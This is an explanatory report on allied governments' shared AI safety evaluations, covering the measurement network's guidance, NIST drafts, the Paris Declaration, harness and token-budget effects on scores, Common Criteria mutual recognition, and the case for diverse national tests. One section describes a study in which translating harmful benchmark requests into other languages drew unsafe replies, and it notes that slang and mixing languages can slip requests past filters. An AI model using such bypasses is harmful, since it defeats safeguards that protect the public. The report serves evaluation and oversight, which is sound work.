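# Shared AI safety tests and defences among allied countries: the risk of shared blind spots

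## What allied governments are standardising, and what a monoculture is

Governments have begun to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have been working towards common testing methods. In autumn 2026, some of them promised common standards, common tools and a shared store of results. Common tests would give governments comparable results and cost less, and might let one country accept another's findings instead of repeating the work. But governments that test in the same way may also overlook the same dangers.

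Suppose ten governments want to know whether a new model can give a novice useful help with making a nerve agent. All ten use the same test of 200 questions. A second language model marks the answers against a checklist that chemists wrote, but nobody has noticed that it gives no credit for a correct procedure unless the steps are in a numbered list. The new model gets the chemistry right but writes in continuous prose, so it scores close to zero. Each government takes the other nine low scores as confirmation of its own, although all ten came from the same defective test.

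With ten different tests, one team might have used human markers and caught the problem. But all ten teams might also have picked similar language models as markers and made the same mistake at ten times the price. Either way, officials could not have compared the ten scores.

### The terms

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model, or to a system (a model plus the software around it), to measure what it can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable evaluation whose scores people compare across models. The grader scores the answers and may be a program, a person or another language model (an "LLM judge"). Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

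A miss is a test's failure to flag a danger that is present, and the miss rate is how often this happens. A false alarm is the opposite error, the flagging of a danger that is absent. Two checks show correlated failure when they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If each of two tests has miss rate *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

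If two tests each miss one dangerous model in ten and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both tests miss one dangerous model in a hundred. At ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5 in a hundred. At ρ = 1, both miss ten in a hundred, and the second test catches nothing the first one missed.

A monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, is the extreme case of sharing, in which many parties rely on the same component and one flaw affects them all. Running a common test ten times averages out chance variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct a defect in how those answers are marked. The usual remedy in engineering is design diversity, which means deliberately building redundant checks in different ways so that they fail on different cases. This costs money and also increases false alarms. If ten independent tests each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless models, and one alarm is enough to hold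 a model back, about 40% of harmless models will be held back.

Harmonisation means making different countries' tests, methods or rules the same or compatible. Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results or certificates without repeating the work. Countries can have either without the other. They can all use the same test but still insist on running it themselves, or they can accept each other's results from different tests.

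### Five things that can be common

"Common testing" can mean at least five things, and allied governments have got much further with some than with others.

| What becomes common | In the nerve-agent example | Where allies stand in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and report format | Every report describes its grader in the same place and the same words | Partly shared: a joint glossary exists, an agreed report template does not |
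| Method | Teams write their own questions but choose, run and score them by the same procedure | Shared as voluntary advice, for automated tests only |
| The instrument: test items, code, grader | Every team runs the same 200 questions with the same LLM judge | Public benchmarks and software that anyone may use or ignore; a shared repository promised |
| The verdict | One team runs the test and nine governments accept its result | Not shared; two countries intend to work on standards that would "enable recognition" |
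| Defensive tooling | All ten countries rely on the same filter to block chemical-weapons questions | No agreement on common tools; promises to share warnings and incident reports |

Defensive tooling here means software that protects AI systems or uses AI to protect other systems, such as classifiers that screen requests, monitors that track a model's behaviour as it runs, and tools that search code for flaws.

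The danger of a shared miss differs from row to row. A common report format can hide a test's failure if it has no place for the detail that would reveal it, but it cannot cause the failure. A common method is riskier than it looks, because if it covers only typed questions and answers, every country will miss dangers that appear when a model acts on its own. A common instrument gives every country exactly the same defects. A common verdict also removes the chance for a second country to catch the error. A researcher in Tokyo who reran a flawed test might read the answers and see that they were right and the scores wrong, but under mutual recognition she never runs it. A flaw in shared defensive tooling does a different kind of harm, since an attacker who gets past the filter in one country can get past it in all of them.

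### The Network

Most of the agreed work comes from one body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES ("the Network"). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and two US government departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco, according to an announcement at the time by NIST, the US standards agency.

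The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and by February 2026 the Network was publishing under its present name and had refocused its work on the science of measurement. Members were also dropping the word "safety" from their own names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US institute, which sits inside NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

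The February 2026 statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may hold in one language and fail in another. Few careful researchers would dispute these points, but none of the points specifies which test a government should run. The members also listed five open questions, including how flexible a report template should be, on which the participants in San Diego could not agree. Report templates belong to the least dangerous row of the table, so this disagreement suggests that a common test was still far off at the start of the year.

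The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. Some members have also tested models together. The US and UK institutes, for instance, have run joint exercises, including one on a model before its release.

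### The July 2026 guidance

*Best Practice*, a twenty-page guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who do not work for the company that built the model. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often a language model, marks the results.

Its passage on comparability is the most relevant to shared blind spots. The Network distinguishes between how answers are scored and how they are produced. Scoring "should always be comparable", which means using the same criteria, rubrics (written marking schemes) and graders. Otherwise, a gap between two scores might come from the marking rather than the models. The prompts and settings used to produce answers need not be so uniform. An evaluator should hold a prompt constant to learn how it works across models, but find the prompt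 that suits a particular model to learn the most that model can do.

Read strictly, the rule on graders covers only comparisons between models, between versions of a model, or between points in time, so an institute in Ottawa can satisfy it with a grader that no other country uses. But the same reasoning applies to countries, because a difference in graders would also spoil a comparison between Ottawa's scores and Tokyo's. A government that accepts this reasoning and wants to compare its scores with those of other countries therefore has a reason to adopt their grader, which is the defective part in the nerve-agent example.

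The looser rule on elicitation has the opposite effect, because two institutes can run the same questions with the same marking and still differ in how hard and how cleverly they push the model. If one gets a much higher score, the others learn that their own prompts failed to bring out an ability the model has. The Network still asks evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because tuning on the final questions would inflate the model's score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for first exploration, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported result, and recording every change.

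The guidance offers two protections against a defective grader. Evaluators should check an LLM judge against human markings on a representative sample of answers. They "may also consider" using several judges or rubrics, measuring how far these agree, and statistically correcting a large batch of machine scores with a small batch of human ones. The human check is the firmer recommendation, and it would probably have exposed the numbered-list defect, provided the sample included answers in prose. Using several judges is compatible with the consistent scoring that evaluators should "always" have, since they can apply the same panel to every model, but it remains optional.

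Convenience also leads governments towards the same tests. The guidance assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, and its first step is a survey of public benchmarks. It points them to two pieces of free software, Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both put questions to models, handle errors, log the results and come with many public benchmarks installed. The Network recommends such software because home-made code has more bugs and is harder for others to check. It also counts previously reported results in a benchmark's favour. And it tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies in case they are testing a faulty copy of the model. Each piece of advice makes sense, but together they could produce a monoculture that no government agreed to, because they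 draw newcomers towards the same few tests and the same code, and put the burden of explanation on whoever gets a different result.

The members warn about this in the guidance, at least for automation. They write that choosing to automate the marking creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted to know. They also note that more varied test items make it less likely that quirks shared by the items will distort the result.

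### One national draft behind ten members' advice

Much of the guidance comes from NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI released it as a first public draft on 30 January 2026, and the Network was still citing that draft in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for voluntary use. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network follows the first two and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It adopts the draft's three design principles (comparability, realism and control of costs) and refers readers to the draft for detail in nearly every chapter.

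The United States has been open about this influence. The consensus reached in San Diego reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and CAISI takes part to advance practices that "reflect American values". The centre's current mandate includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

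The risk of shared blind spots depends more on how concentrated the drafting is than on the motive. If the draft has a gap, the ten members' joint advice probably has it too. The centre that wrote the draft is also small, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In early November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its safety assessments of particular AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

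The Network also borrowed from other sources, though, chiefly UK AISI's elicitation protocol and a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications. And NIST itself does not push for uniformity everywhere. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, NIST AI 200-2, which helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

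### What the common method leaves out

The members' July guidance does not cover how to build a new evaluation. It also excludes tests of safeguards, in which testers try to get past a model's protections, and agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks by itself (though many of the same practices apply there). It does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how a model is inclined to behave rather than what it can do. It also leaves out assessments that need expert judges, open-world evaluations, and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help.

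Most of the dangers that worry governments fall under these headings. Whether a model would escape its operators' control depends on agents and propensities, and whether it could give a terrorist real help depends on safeguards and uplift. So at present allied governments have a common method mainly for measuring what a model knows and can answer. The Network has no guidance on the rest, so its guidance could not give them a shared blind spot there.

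The Network's members have said their next best practices will give particular attention to agents. Meanwhile, the US centre has acted first on uplift with a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. If the Network treats that draft as it treated AI 800-2, all members will again start from an American text.

### Paris, Ottawa and Oslo

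Nine governments and nine companies made the most ambitious promises in a declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Only four of the Network's ten members signed, and the United States and the European Union did not.

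The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, reproduced in full by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), commits its signatories to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, evaluation tools and methods. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared, publicly accessible repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols (procedures for attacking a model to find its weak points), benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They also give the Network a part in making methods and results more comparable.

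This extends to the third row of the table, the instrument, which the Network's guidance had left to each evaluator. It also raises a problem the Network had already described, which is that a model scores higher than its abilities warrant if it saw a test's questions during training. One defence is to keep the questions private, but a public repository exposes whatever test items go into it. In one of the papers the members published alongside the July guidance, Canada's institute argued for openness about methods while withholding sensitive material such as biological and cyber test sets. The declaration allows this because it is limited to "non-sensitive" findings.

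It is uncertain how much will come of it. In *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency calls the same text a "call". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. Its firmest promise is strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards, so each country is free to set its own.

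Britain and Canada had renewed a narrower partnership on 13 October, set out in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake" of AI security practices. Of all these texts, this comes closest to the fourth row, the verdict, though it still falls well short. Interoperable standards can differ as long as they work together, and the two governments hope to see security practices recognised but don't mention accepting each other's test results. They will explore coordinated evaluations, and they mention common international standards only as an area in which to identify priorities for later.

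The same announcement mentions the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2026 its members jointly called on organisations to act on the cyber risks of AI, and Britain and Canada will use its channels for sensitive reports. Neither the call nor the reporting arrangement is a standard for testing or securing AI models. NATO appears in none of these agreements, and any military standards it has for AI are separate from this civilian cooperation.

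None of these texts obliges allies to use the same tests. The Network's guidance is advice, and the US centre works through voluntary guidelines and voluntary agreements with developers. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the two countries agreed on 12 November to share good practice in testing, states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, whichever test is used. A government could write its own questions and hire its own chemists to mark the answers without breaking any of these agreements.

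## The case for common tests and accepted results

Many officials and researchers want allied governments to make less use of that freedom by running the same tests in the same way and, eventually, accepting each other's results. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said in a December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

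The serious argument behind that slogan starts with how much a test score depends on things other than the model.

### Scores from different set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports the model's results with two harnesses (the software that runs a model through a test). With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the other, OpenAI's own software kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. At low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

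An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn.

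UK AISI has also found large differences in tests of hacking, a more dangerous ability than playing puzzle games. It varied the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may process on a task (a token is a word or part of a word). It then estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

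So two institutes could give the same model the same hacking tasks with different token budgets and differ sevenfold on how long a job it can do. They would also disagree about how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A low budget that was harmless two years ago therefore leads testers to underestimate each new model by more.

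This is why the more careful advocates of comparability ask for results across a range of compute budgets instead of a single agreed score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, recommends comparing models over a large shared range, above all where safety or policy is at stake. Ten governments following this advice would each publish the same curve of scores against compute.

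The case for common tests is much stronger for some tests than for others. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that changing only the scaffold (the prompts and tools around a model) moved results on a coding benchmark by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. But when it varied the prompt and the randomness setting on a multiple-choice science test, the average score stayed between 74% and 80%, and chance could account for the difference. Uncoordinated testing harms comparisons of agents most, and the Network's July guidance does not cover agents.

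The public record of test results is also poor. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. They could compare the same measurement across organisations in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. That threshold does not account for chance, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Readers can seldom find out how much, because 96.5% of the measurements lacked at least one setting needed to repeat them.

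### Who can afford to test

Repeating good tests is expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra twelve times, at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, and its listed costs total about $360,000. If ten governments each repeated the full set, they would spend about $3.6 million testing one model on puzzle games, which is more than a third of the American testing centre's annual budget. Hacking tests can be just as expensive, because the latest models were still improving when AISI allowed them more than 100 million tokens per task.

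Skilled people are scarce as well. When the Network published its guidance in July, the French institute, INESIA, wrote a companion paper for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should first work out what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then run light tests to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile. This is sensible advice for a small institute, but one that follows it will often stop before the 30-million-token run.

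Access to models may be the tightest limit. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar. The American centre has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company might open an unreleased model to one or two governments for a few weeks, but it is very unlikely to do so for eleven, each with its own test and security arrangements. Small countries have the least to offer in return. If they can't use somebody else's result, they will probably have none before the model is on sale.

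Countries can also share tests without accepting each other's results. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) call for "portability", meaning that one institution can run another's evaluation without much engineering work. They expect this to save governments money and let more outsiders check developers' claims. But portability does not give a country access to the models, and the country still pays to run the tests.

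### Shopping for a lenient tester

If institutes test differently, a developer can choose the one most likely to give a convenient result. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks but low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, and testers can easily produce low scores without cheating. A small token budget or a harness that discards the model's reasoning is enough to lower the score, and the model will then seem to lack a dangerous ability even if it has it.

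The evidence that this happens in AI is indirect. Voluntary agreements let developers choose whom they work with, and the large gaps between set-ups show that the choice could matter. Outsiders would also struggle to notice. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings that others would need to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. A developer that wants to find the dangers in its own model would choose the strictest tester, but governments can hardly rely on every developer to do so.

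A common test removes the opportunity to seek out a lenient tester only if every tester applies it equally strictly. Without that condition, mutual recognition makes things worse, because a lenient laboratory that would have misled one government can mislead ten if ten countries accept its certificate. Accepting each other's results therefore also requires inspecting the testers, which is the difficult part.

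### One careful tool or ten hasty ones

Test software can go wrong in many ways. Epoch AI found that some model hosting companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and that one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores on a benchmark of computer tasks did not match its official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Their system was shutting down each task as soon as it exceeded its allotted computing resources.

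The best argument for a shared testing tool is that it helps teams catch their own mistakes. When others have run the same test and published their scores, each team knows roughly what result to expect. Errors take much longer to find when teams use different tools. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that more than two dozen harnesses, the software used to run these tests, are in use, and that scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face needed a lengthy investigation to establish that conflicting scores for one model came from different harnesses.

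A truncated answer or a task that the system kills early lowers the score, which in a test for danger means a miss. Ten small institutes writing their own software in a hurry would produce many misses, probably including some of the same ones. A single tool that ten teams use and repair should produce fewer, but whether that makes up for the lost independence has to be calculated.

However, comparing scores does not expose a fault that every team shares, as in the nerve-agent example. Everyone who used the official ARC-AGI-3 harness got the same low scores for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found the cause only by reading the model's attempts and building a different harness.

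### A verdict that is harder to dismiss

That episode also shows how easily a company can dispute a result. OpenAI had good grounds, and ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses. But a company that receives an unwelcome finding about bioweapons could object on weaker grounds, for example that the harness was unrealistic or that no criminal would pay for so many tokens. If the company and ten governments had agreed to the set-up beforehand, it would be much harder for the company to object.

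Governments have reasons to dismiss each other's test results. NIST acknowledges that the American centre promotes U.S. interests in the Network, and a French official could reasonably keep that in mind when reading the centre's findings, especially those about a French model. A result that both governments had promised in advance to accept would be more awkward to ignore.

This seems plausible, but nobody has yet issued a common verdict on an AI model, so there is no record to judge it by. A common verdict would be hard to dismiss even if it rested on a bad test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and officials already describe AI evaluations as if they were formal standards. Formal standards get their authority from agreement among experts, whereas AI companies design and promote many of the evaluations.

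### How mutual recognition works

Governments have long accepted each other's tests in other fields, including aviation and medicines. The closest precedent for AI is probably the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept certificates issued by other members.

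1. A national body accredits a laboratory after checking its staff, equipment and procedures. The laboratory is usually a private company, and the maker of the product pays it.
2. Member governments assess each other's certification bodies. Experts from other countries watch a new body handle real cases before its certificates count abroad, and they return from time to time to check again.
3. The maker sets out what its product protects against. The laboratory tests these claims, and the certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
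4. Other members accept the certificate, so the maker does not have to pay for the same test in each country.

A buyer in Norway never sees the laboratory in Malaysia that examined her firewall, so she relies on somebody having checked the people who check the laboratory. No such arrangement exists for AI. It would require British experts, for example, to watch Japanese experts test a model, with the developer's permission, and judge whether the Japanese testers had tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do.

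### What the Common Criteria members learned

The arrangement dates from 1999. It had 26 members in 2014 and 36 by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. In March 2023, 18 members could issue certificates. All five countries the portal has announced since then joined as "consuming" members, which accept certificates but don't issue them. Cyprus is one of them. Its Digital Security Authority lists the arrangement's shared aims as high and consistent standards of evaluation and a better supply of evaluated products. Cyprus, which has about a million people, benefits from other countries' laboratories without having to run its own certification scheme.

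Larger countries have also found certification a burden. Singapore left in 2015 because it could not give the programme the resources it thought adequate, rejoined a year later as a consumer of certificates, and qualified to issue them in 2019. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021. Britain had done so in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that running a scheme was no longer a good use of resources. These cases support the argument from scarcity, but Britain's reasons also cast doubt on the value of certification itself. The centre thought that testing individual products mattered less and less to overall security, and few British developers or customers were asking for certificates.

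A certificate also covers less than many buyers might suppose, because it applies only to the claims the maker chose to have tested, at a stated depth of examination. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends certified products because they reduce risk, but warns that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Since 2019, certificates have moved to an archive list after five years. An AI certificate would have to expire far sooner, since developers can alter a model or the software around it within weeks.

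In 2014 the members agreed to recognise less than before. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, with deeper examination of the product at each higher level, and members had previously recognised certificates up to level 4. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* sets out the new terms. Members now recognise a certificate up to level 4 only if the laboratory tested the product against a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, makers and laboratories write this detailed set of requirements and tests together for one type of product. Without such a profile, the other members recognise the certificate only up to level 2, however deeply the laboratory examined the product.

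The members' official aims were to raise the security of certified products without making them more expensive or slower to reach the market, to get results that were "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and to spare makers from certifying a product several times against similar national requirements. But atsec (2013), the blog of a company that tests products under the scheme, complained that the arrangement had never specified the competence required of laboratories and national schemes, and had no proper procedures for overseeing them, so it could not ensure comparable results.

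These accounts suggest that recognition shrank because results at the higher levels depend more on the judgement of the particular laboratory, which members could not reliably check from abroad. Members went on trusting each other where the examination was fairly shallow, or where they had written the test down in detail together. If AI testing follows the same pattern, governments will find it easiest to accept foreign results from automated question-and-answer tests, and hardest to accept those from expert attempts to break a model's safeguards, where the outcome depends a good deal on who is trying.

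### Trade, and the countries left outside

Businesses like mutual recognition because it saves them money. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* predicts that standardised evaluations will make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders and easier for newcomers to compete, but gives no figures.

Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo's *Regionalism in Standards* (2008) compared trade in ordinary goods across industries with and without regional agreements on standards. It found that such agreements increased trade between the participating countries, but not necessarily with the rest of the world. When members harmonised their standards, exports from excluded countries could fall, especially to markets where the common standard was stricter than the old one. Mutual recognition was better for excluded countries, unless members refused to extend it to goods made elsewhere.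 In that case, members traded more with each other and bought less from everyone else.

An AI agreement could help or hurt developers outside the member countries, depending on whose models it covers. If allies accepted one another's certificates for any model, a Brazilian developer could have its model tested once, in Canada, and sell it in all the member countries. If they accepted certificates only for models from member countries, the same developer might face ten separate tests while its Canadian rival faced one. The sums involved are probably small for now, because few governments require a test before an AI model goes on sale, so there is little duplicate testing to remove. Recognition could first save companies significant money in the European Union, which requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models.

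### The least demanding member

Critics worry that if ten governments must agree on a test, they will choose one that the least demanding of them can accept. The Common Criteria offer some evidence for this. All 26 members had to sign the 2014 terms, under which they recognise only the lowest two of seven levels unless there is a jointly written profile.

Countries can use a common test without agreeing on a pass mark. Ten governments could use the same measure of hacking ability and still disagree about the score at which a company should hold a model back. Countries that share a minimum standard can also go further. A group of European countries continued to recognise Common Criteria certificates at higher levels among themselves, under a separate agreement called SOG-IS.

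The worry is harder to answer when the weakness is too little effort put into a test. Suppose the ten settle on a budget of 2.5 million tokens because that is what the poorest institute can pay for. On AISI's figures, all ten would then report that the best models can handle hacking tasks of about 2 hours, when the better estimate is 14 hours. Accepting results has an advantage here over only sharing a test, because one rich institute can run the expensive version and nobody has to lower the budget to what the poorest can afford. But the other nine countries would then no longer test the models themselves.

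### Tests that outlive their usefulness

A test that many countries adopt early may also be hard to get rid of. Paskov and colleagues favour standards but warn that rigid ones could hold back a field as young as AI evaluation and do harm. Benchmarks also become less useful as their questions leak into training data. Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent group of independent researchers, attached to the EU's AI bodies, to keep revising the standards.

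The Common Criteria had this trouble well before the reform. Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, thought the scheme put form ahead of content and was too rigid to keep up with technology. The reform itself was slow. The members agreed on their new direction in September 2012. Nearly a year later, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them of the new kind. The first new ones came out in February 2015, 29 months after the agreement. AISI had estimated, using its smaller token budget, that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double six times in 29 months.

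ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra then scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort when it used OpenAI's preferred harness. Once every model scores close to 100% on a test, it can't be used to compare them. ARC Prize can write a new benchmark on its own, but ten governments would have to negotiate one.

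The need for comparable results makes it harder to replace a test that no longer works, because every change breaks the link with earlier scores. Officials who have built up three years of scores will be reluctant to start again, and the longer the series, the stronger their reason to keep the old test. They can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, and by setting an expiry date for each version when they adopt it. Both cost money, and an expiry date works only if a replacement is ready by then.

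## The case for keeping national tests different

A government that writes its own test can drop the test when it stops working, without spending years persuading its allies to agree. It may also catch a danger that every other country's test misses. On this view, each institute should write its own questions, choose its own graders and set its own token budgets. When two institutes disagree about a model, they should find out why before assuming that one of them made a mistake.

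Hardly anyone writing about AI evaluation argues outright for keeping national tests different. Many warn about uniformity, but most of them still recommend some coordination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced regulatory experimentation as a drawback of international coordination, but also warns that without coordination firms can relocate to avoid stricter rules. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies American ideas about federalism to AI, favours many overlapping authorities but recommends that they coordinate on existential risks. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* lists the limited diversity of evaluators among the field's problems and then proposes a consortium. Anyone who wants the full case has to assemble it from economics, reliability engineering and banking regulation, where the argument is older.

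### Harms that nobody listed

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), by an independent researcher in Bengaluru, makes the most direct argument from AI testing. It concludes that it usually takes evaluators from a different setting to notice which harms a test leaves out. A test of a model's safeguards starts from a list of harms to look for, and the list reflects the people who wrote it, who mostly work in English and have American or British law in mind. Automated tools can check for the listed harms more thoroughly than people can, but they won't find a harm that isn't on the list.

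Two older cases support this. Academic cryptographers spent about two decades checking the mathematics of their systems. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines in 1993, he traced almost all of it to errors in implementation and human procedure, which the cryptographers had not been examining. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, had been in clinical use for decades when Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin.

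Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Gaikwad used software to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then gave all six versions to a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model marked the replies as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad set aside 25 requests about copyright, because Llama could not write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba even when it did not refuse, which left 75 requests in each language. Llama gave 35 unsafe replies out of 375 in the five other languages and none in English, so ten governments that all ran only the English version would have found no unsafe replies.

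These figures are shaky because no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results and the model is small and dates from 2024. All the requests also came from one English-language list, so the result is a reason to add more languages to a common test, and the Network already advises evaluators to consider different languages. The experiment doesn't show what the argument needs, which is that testers in Nairobi would list harms that testers in London leave out. The closest evidence Gaikwad cites for that is UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries from 155 African experts. UbuntuGuard found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

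In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that countries should be able to design and audit tests that fit their own languages, laws and security risks. Deshmukh cites studies that found caste and religious stereotypes in language models, which Western fairness benchmarks capture poorly. It is less clear that the argument extends to nerve agents, because the chemistry is the same in every country. But people ask for it in different ways. Slang, local euphemisms and mixing two languages can all get a request past a filter, and Gaikwad notes that translation tends to remove them.

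Language is only one possible gap. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) discusses the American draft guidelines on automated benchmarks, which much of the Network's advice draws on. If evaluators test models only through a programming interface and score only their accuracy, they will not measure how consistently the finished product answers, which sources it uses, or whether its safety mechanisms hold. Ten institutes that follow the same draft would all miss these things. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns of "premature convergence on a small set of protocols or environments" in tests where a model interacts with people or software. The Network plans to address this kind of test next.

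### How much a second test adds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between outside assessments that confirm a developer's work, for instance by repeating its tests, and those that check the same safety claim by different methods. The value of a different method depends on how often it fails on the same models as the first. Dividing the probability that both tests miss by the miss rate *p* gives the chance that the second test misses a model that has already got past the first:

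$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}) = p + \rho(1-p).$$

If two national tests each miss one dangerous model in ten and their misses are uncorrelated, the second test catches 90% of the dangerous models that the first missed. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the second test catches only 45% of them.

For more than two testers, reliability engineers have a simple tool, the beta-factor model, which they use to estimate how often all the backup systems in a plant will fail together. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike every component at once, such as a flood or a design error that they all share. The remaining failures are independent. Applied to *n* testers, this gives

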